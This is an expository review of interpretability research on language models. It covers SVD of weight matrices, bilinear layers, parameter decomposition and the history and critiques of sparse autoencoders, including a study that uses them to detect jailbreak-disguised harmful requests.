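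The triangle of three features from the toy models shows both problems together. Suppose that a matrix reads each feature along its own direction and writes it back along the same one. The matrix is then

$$w_1w_1^{\top}+w_2w_2^{\top}+w_3w_3^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's singular values are equal, so the SVD returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular singular vectors, and no such pair includes more than one of the three features.

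Millidge and Black accepted the limit. They suggested that if a network places related features close together, a singular vector may capture a useful average of them. They also conceded that their method could not rule out that the network uses mixtures of several singular vectors. The team was already trying sparse coding, which can return more directions than dimensions.

A third commenter pointed out that readable clusters can arise without a neural network. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, counts how often each word occurs in each document and takes the SVD of the resulting table. The vectors often have recognisable themes because words on the same subject occur in the same documents. The commenter thought some of GPT-2's clusters might reflect the same statistics, most likely in the early layers, where Millidge and Black had described loose "association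 clusters" such as words from sports articles.

The short post on language-model internals gives this some indirect support. Conjecture found a power law in how tokens vary together across 100,000 sequences of ordinary text, and concluded that the weights probably mimic the statistics of their training data. The post also claimed that the weights follow a nearly Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which the team corrected after a commenter noticed that extreme values were too common. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* tracks the Pythia models through 142 checkpoints and reports that most weights start out Gaussian and develop heavier tails early in training. Training therefore changes the weights a good deal, but these overall statistics don't show whether singular vectors are the parts that matter.

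Later work also casts doubt on the choice to read only the strongest vectors. Millidge and Black found the vectors of MLP matrices mostly unreadable beyond about the hundredth, and could not tell whether the network made little use of them or whether words were a poor way to describe them. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) makes the first explanation less likely. It compared trained transformers with random matrices and found clear signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest. The vectors for these values overlapped with important directions in the activations.

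### Whether the result conflicts with polytopes

A commenter asked how the new post fitted with the polytope work, since Black and colleagues had treated a vector's length as important and the SVD method uses only its direction. The team agreed that it did not fit, because the method assumes a pure directions view, and said they were trying many perspectives without committing to any.

The two results are easier to reconcile than that answer suggests, because they concern different parts of the computation. Millidge and Black argued that directions should work well in the residual stream, because it is mostly linear and layers read from and write to it through matrices. The nonlinear steps happen inside the layers. An OV matrix has no activation function in the middle, so no nonlinearity alters its read-scale-write steps once the attention pattern is set. Each step of an MLP's input matrix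 writes to many neurons, and the activation function then changes each neuron separately. The step's read direction may be meaningful, but the step doesn't pass through the layer as a unit. Millidge and Black stated that their method would miss nonlinear representations and warned against reading too much into the ease of finding linear ones.

### Weight-based work since 2025

Several later projects keep the SVD but test its directions on real inputs. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) gave every singular direction in GPT-2 small a mask value between 0 and 1. They trained these values to preserve the model's predictions while lowering the mask on as many directions as possible. When a direction's mask is 0, the model receives that direction's value from a slightly altered prompt instead of the original.

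One task was to complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". With about 9% of the directions, the model reached 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the whole model. On a task about comparing numbers, the reduced model kept about 5% of directions but matched the full model's answer only a third of the time. The selected directions preserved the model's predictions much better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values did, so a direction's singular value is a poor guide to its importance for a task. The method can only strengthen or weaken the directions that the SVD supplies, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, without proof, that these are the right ones.

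Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak make a similar assumption in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026). They treat each step of an MLP matrix as a detector joined to an effector and measure its direct contribution to the model's predictions. In the GPT-2 family, this was orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a second network.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, argue that decomposing a whole matrix is a mistake. They cut each matrix of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of columns and decomposed the blocks separately. For the MLP output matrix in layer 12, after subtracting what a random direction would account for, the average direction from the blocks accounted for 12.2% of the layer's output on real text, compared with 1.5% for the whole-matrix SVD.

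That comparison favours the blocks, because directions from different blocks can overlap and count the same output more than once. The whole-matrix directions are perpendicular, so their shares of the output can't add up to more than 100%. The default settings allow 36 directions, so the average share is at most 1/36, or 2.8%. At 1.5% each, the whole-matrix directions together cover more than half of the output. The blocks are also arbitrary, since reordering an MLP's neurons would change the blocks without changing what the MLP computes.

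A more radical option is to change the network so that its weights are easier to decompose. Sharkey had proposed bilinear layers for this in 2023. Such a layer has no activation function; each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Any output of the layer then has the form $x^{\top}Qx$, where the weights alone determine the symmetric matrix $Q$. If $Q$ is the matrix from the start of this section, its two directions give

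$$x^{\top}Qx=1.5\,(x_1+x_2)^2+0.5\,(x_1-x_2)^2$$

This approach accounts for the whole computation, including the nonlinear part. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) developed it on small models in *Weight-based Decomposition*, which cites Millidge and Black's finding as a precedent. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025), which Sharkey co-authored, used it to find a circuit in a model trained on children's stories. After a word such as "not", the circuit switches the model's predictions from negative words to positive ones. Two directions reproduced the circuit's activity fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 when it was active.

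Pearce and colleagues chose that circuit as a good example, but most of the output features they examined had similarly simple approximations. The approach must start from a list of meaningful outputs, which in deeper models came from sparse autoencoders. The directions are also still perpendicular, which they expect to limit interpretability in complicated cases.

Parameter decomposition drops the perpendicular requirement. It splits each weight matrix into read-write pieces, as the SVD does, but allows more pieces than the matrix's rank and learns which of them each input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced this form of the method to cut the cost of an earlier version. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the output of a matrix for the input $x_t$ at token $t$ as

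$$\hat y_t=\sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^{\top}x_t)\,u_c$$

where $g_{t,c}$ is zero if piece $c$ plays no part at that token. The SVD has no such switch, so all its steps act on every input that has any component along their read directions.

The largest test so far is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire project whose team includes Braun and Sharkey from the old Conjecture group. The team trained the pieces so that, on any input, removing any combination of the unneeded ones would leave the model's output unchanged. During training, they used an adversarial search to find the combinations whose removal would change the output most. This is a much harder test than deleting one fire vector, and it selects pieces by their effect on the output instead of by their strength.

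The method also gave interpretable results for attention, including the QK matrices that Millidge and Black could not interpret. For example, one pair of pieces detects the word "it" together with a form of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted pieces partly by the texts that activate them, which suggests that the earlier failure came more from translating vectors into words than from the weights. They also rewrote by hand part of how the model predicts emotions. However, the method needs data and a training run to find the pieces, so it lacks the SVD's main convenience. The model they decomposed also has only four layers and 67 million parameters.

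## Sparse autoencoders and the work that followed

The SVD lim ​its the number of directions it can find, so Conjecture's team turned to the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published their first results in December 2022 as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They published before finishing the work so that others could start using the method.

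### The autoencoder and its loss

An activation vector $x$ is a list of $h$ numbers. The autoencoder turns it into a list $c$ of $J$ coefficients, one per dictionary element, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$c=\text{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=Dc$$

The matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ determine how strongly each dictionary element responds to the input. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary elements, each a direction of length 1. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these elements, weighted by the coefficients. Because $J$ can be larger than $h$, the dictionary can hold more directions than the layer has neurons.

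Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise

$$L=\frac{1}{h}\lVert x-Dc\rVert^2+\frac{\alpha}{J}\lvert c\rvert$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, averaged over the $h$ numbers. The second term is the L1 penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero. Here $|c|$ is the sum of the coefficients and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The dictionary elements must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making them longer and the coefficients smaller.

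The loss does not reward finding the directions that the original network uses, so an autoencoder might rebuild the activations well from other directions. Mathematicians had already proved that minimising an L1 penalty can recover the true features under some conditions, but the team was still slightly surprised that such a simple network recovered them.

### A test with known features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge generated 512 features as random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each artificial activation vector combined about five of them, at strengths between 0 and 1, and some features were more common than others. The team also wanted features to occur together, as they do in real text, but a commenter noticed that the procedure had only correlated how common the features were, so they still occurred independently of one another.

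The team scored each dictionary by its mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) to the true features. For each true feature $F_g$, one finds the dictionary element $D_j$ that points most nearly the same way, and then averages these similarities over all $G$ features:

$$\text{MMCS}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j\,\cos(D_j,F_g)$$

For the triangle of three features in a plane, a dictionary that contains all three directions scores 1. A dictionary with only the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores (1 + 0.87 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.46.

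The autoencoder recovered nearly all the features when $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary had as many entries as there were true features. Dictionaries up to eight times too large also worked but needed a higher $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was too low, the reconstruction could be accurate even though the dictionary was wrong.

In a real network, nobody has the true features to compare with. The team therefore proposed three substitute checks:

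1. Count the dead elements, which never activate. In the toy data, these almost never appeared unless the dictionary was larger than the true number of features or the penalty was too strong.
2. Look for "loss stickiness", a range of $\alpha$ over which both parts of the loss stay roughly constant. In the toy data, recovery was good in this range.
3. Calculate the MMCS between each dictionary and larger ones. Dictionaries can go wrong in many different ways, so if two of them agree, they have probably both found the true features.

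### The language model and the 100,000 features

The team then trained autoencoders on the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters and 1,024 neurons in each MLP layer. The MMCS between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. This was better than the 0.14 or so expected from random directions, but dictionaries of different sizes had mostly learned different features. The loss had no clear sticky range. Even the largest dictionary, with 102,400 elements, had no dead elements.

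If the rule from the toy data held, the lack of dead elements meant that even this dictionary was too small and that the layer represented more than 100,000 features. The team called this "very weak, tentative evidence" and warned that if the figure was right, extracting a large model's features might cost more than training the model.

The estimate was unreliable because the other two checks had shown that the toy data were a poor guide to this model. An element can also stay alive because it responds to noise, or because training stopped too early. The largest autoencoder had about 210 million weights, nearly seven times as many as the language model itself, and the team had collected only about 15 million vectors to train it. The low MMCS also cast doubt on the estimate, since dictionaries that had found the true features should have agreed with each other.

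In January and February 2023, the team tried a much smaller language model, with 64 neurons per MLP layer, and harder toy data with eight features per dimension. *Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, showed that the results for the language model and the toy data now looked much more alike. They suspected that the earlier mismatch came from severe undertraining. They now estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features, of which roughly 600 were easy to label. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". But they marked six of the 31 features in a random sample as polysemantic or possibly so, and some of the others also look mixed, such as one for the word "parking" and the token "Im".

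### What Sharkey would have changed

In a later review of the report, Sharkey regretted publishing a specific number of features, because many readers had taken it more seriously than they should have, given its caveats. He also strongly suspected that the language-model autoencoders were undertrained.

His other regret was dividing the L1 penalty by $J$. If the true features stay the same, a larger dictionary needs roughly the same coefficients to rebuild a vector, but the division lowers the penalty on them. A dictionary eight times larger therefore needs an $\alpha$ eight times higher to keep the penalty as strong. This probably explains much of why the best $\alpha$ rose with dictionary size, which had made good settings harder to find. The division also weakened the penalty most in the largest dictionaries, where the team was looking for dead elements.

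The L1 penalty has another flaw that rescaling cannot fix. Suppose that an autoencoder with a single element has to rebuild the number 2, and that its loss for the guess $x$ is

$$(x-2)^2+|x|$$

For positive $x$, the slope of this loss is $2(x-2)+1$, which is zero at $x=1.5$. The loss there is 1.75, while the loss at the true value of 2 is 2. The autoencoder therefore minimizes the loss by underestimating the feature's strength, which is called shrinkage. With the same penalty, a feature with a true strength of 0.5 or less gets a coefficient of zero and disappears from the reconstruction. Some later designs avoid the problem by dropping the L1 penalty. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

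### Work that grew out of the report

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith replicated the toy result in June 2023 and released their own code. They then studied larger models with Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Sharkey, who supervised the project. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) state in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that Conjecture's report motivated their work.

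They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two open language models. They removed the division by $J$ and used the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activations. Each training run used 5 to 50 million vectors and took less than an hour on one GPU, so the method appeared to need much less compute than Conjecture had feared.

To measure interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4 describe when a feature activates and GPT-3.5 use the description to predict its activations on other text. The dictionary features scored higher on average than individual coordinates, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The scores were also far from perfect, with correlations between predicted and actual activations ranging from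 −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five features in one dictionary.

The dictionaries also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with a dictionary's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between.) The method worked less well on MLP layers, where many elements died; Conjecture had seen the reverse. In one dictionary with twice as many elements as the layer had neurons, fewer than half were active enough to test.

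### Anthropic's parallel work

Anthropic published its results three weeks later, on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, more than 500 times as many as Conjecture had used. They also reset dead dictionary elements during training, pointing them towards inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

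Their main dictionary had 4,096 elements. An annotator scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons. Replacing the MLP activations with their reconstructions preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions, as measured by the loss.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is stronger evidence than a readable list of examples, because the autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's output.

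Bricken and colleagues also compared dictionaries from two models that differed only in their random starting weights. The median feature's activations had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

A feature can split into several as the dictionary grows, which complicates Conjecture's search for the right dictionary size. A dictionary with 512 elements had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. One with 4,096 elements had three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text, and a still larger dictionary had many more. If features keep splitting in this way, two good dictionaries of different sizes need not match, and there may be no single correct number of features.

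Conjecture's report had suggested building models without superposition if sparse autoencoders proved too expensive. Bricken and colleagues tried this and concluded that it wouldn't work for language models, because neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. They imagined a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens for the other features, so its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens and its loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

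### Who deserves the credit

Anthropic had begun studying sparse autoencoders independently. One of its researchers commented under Conjecture's report that the company had recently been working on "very similar things". In its toy-models paper, Anthropic had already proposed searching for feature directions after training.

The two groups were in contact, however. Trenton Bricken commented on Conjecture's report before publication and later replicated its toy result. Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey's team deserves credit for focusing on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one option among several. A member of Cunningham's team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (October 2023) that both Cunningham's team and Anthropic had followed Sharkey's lead, but did not know how directly the report had inspired Anthropic. The report may have influenced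 Anthropic's choice of method, although the idea did not come from it.

Dictionary learning predates both groups' work. Olshausen and Field used it in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Other researchers later applied it to word embeddings, in one case with a sparse autoencoder, and Yun and colleagues applied it to a transformer's residual stream in 2021. Conjecture's contribution was to propose the sparse autoencoder as a remedy for superposition and to show that it could recover known features.

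Sharkey estimated that the report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He also thought that its use by two teams partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quickly. Its use by Cunningham and colleagues is good evidence for that view, but its use by Anthropic's team is weaker evidence because that team was already working on the method.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2025 and 2026

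Researchers soon trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. The cost of training had not prevented this, but it was still unclear whether the autoencoders found the right features. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* questions whether researchers can use the method to find a particular feature they have in mind, such as one relevant to safety. It also points out that the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is usually active on text that has little to do with the bridge.

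In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing whether sparse autoencoders had a practical advantage in detecting harmful requests. The tests included requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was nearly perfect. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new kinds of data. Linear probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations also did worse there, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

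The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find formatting quirks in their dataset that could have misled a classifier. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues matched that kind of result with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). DeepMind's team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as a tool for exploring unexpected behaviour.

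Other researchers questioned the measurements that had made the features seem interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many cases, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from the trained models. The gap was larger in small models than in large ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a similar test on their one-layer model. A high average score can also hide the effect of training. The random models' features mostly responded to single tokens in every layer, whereas the trained models' features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

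In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder version of Conjecture's toy test. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension compared with Conjecture's two, and made some features far more common than others. Three of the four modern autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs almost none, so success depends heavily on both the design and the data.

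Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. The restriction was loose in one version, where each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, which leaves room for substantial learning. The result therefore casts more doubt on the tests than on the features.

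In his review of the Conjecture report, Sharkey had already identified a more basic problem. A sparse autoencoder finds directions that separate a network's activations, but these may not be the units the network computes with. It also doesn't show how the features interact to produce the next layer. Sharkey and Braun have since turned to parameter decomposition, which addresses both problems more directly because it works on the weights. However, its largest published test is on a model slightly smaller than Pythia-70M.
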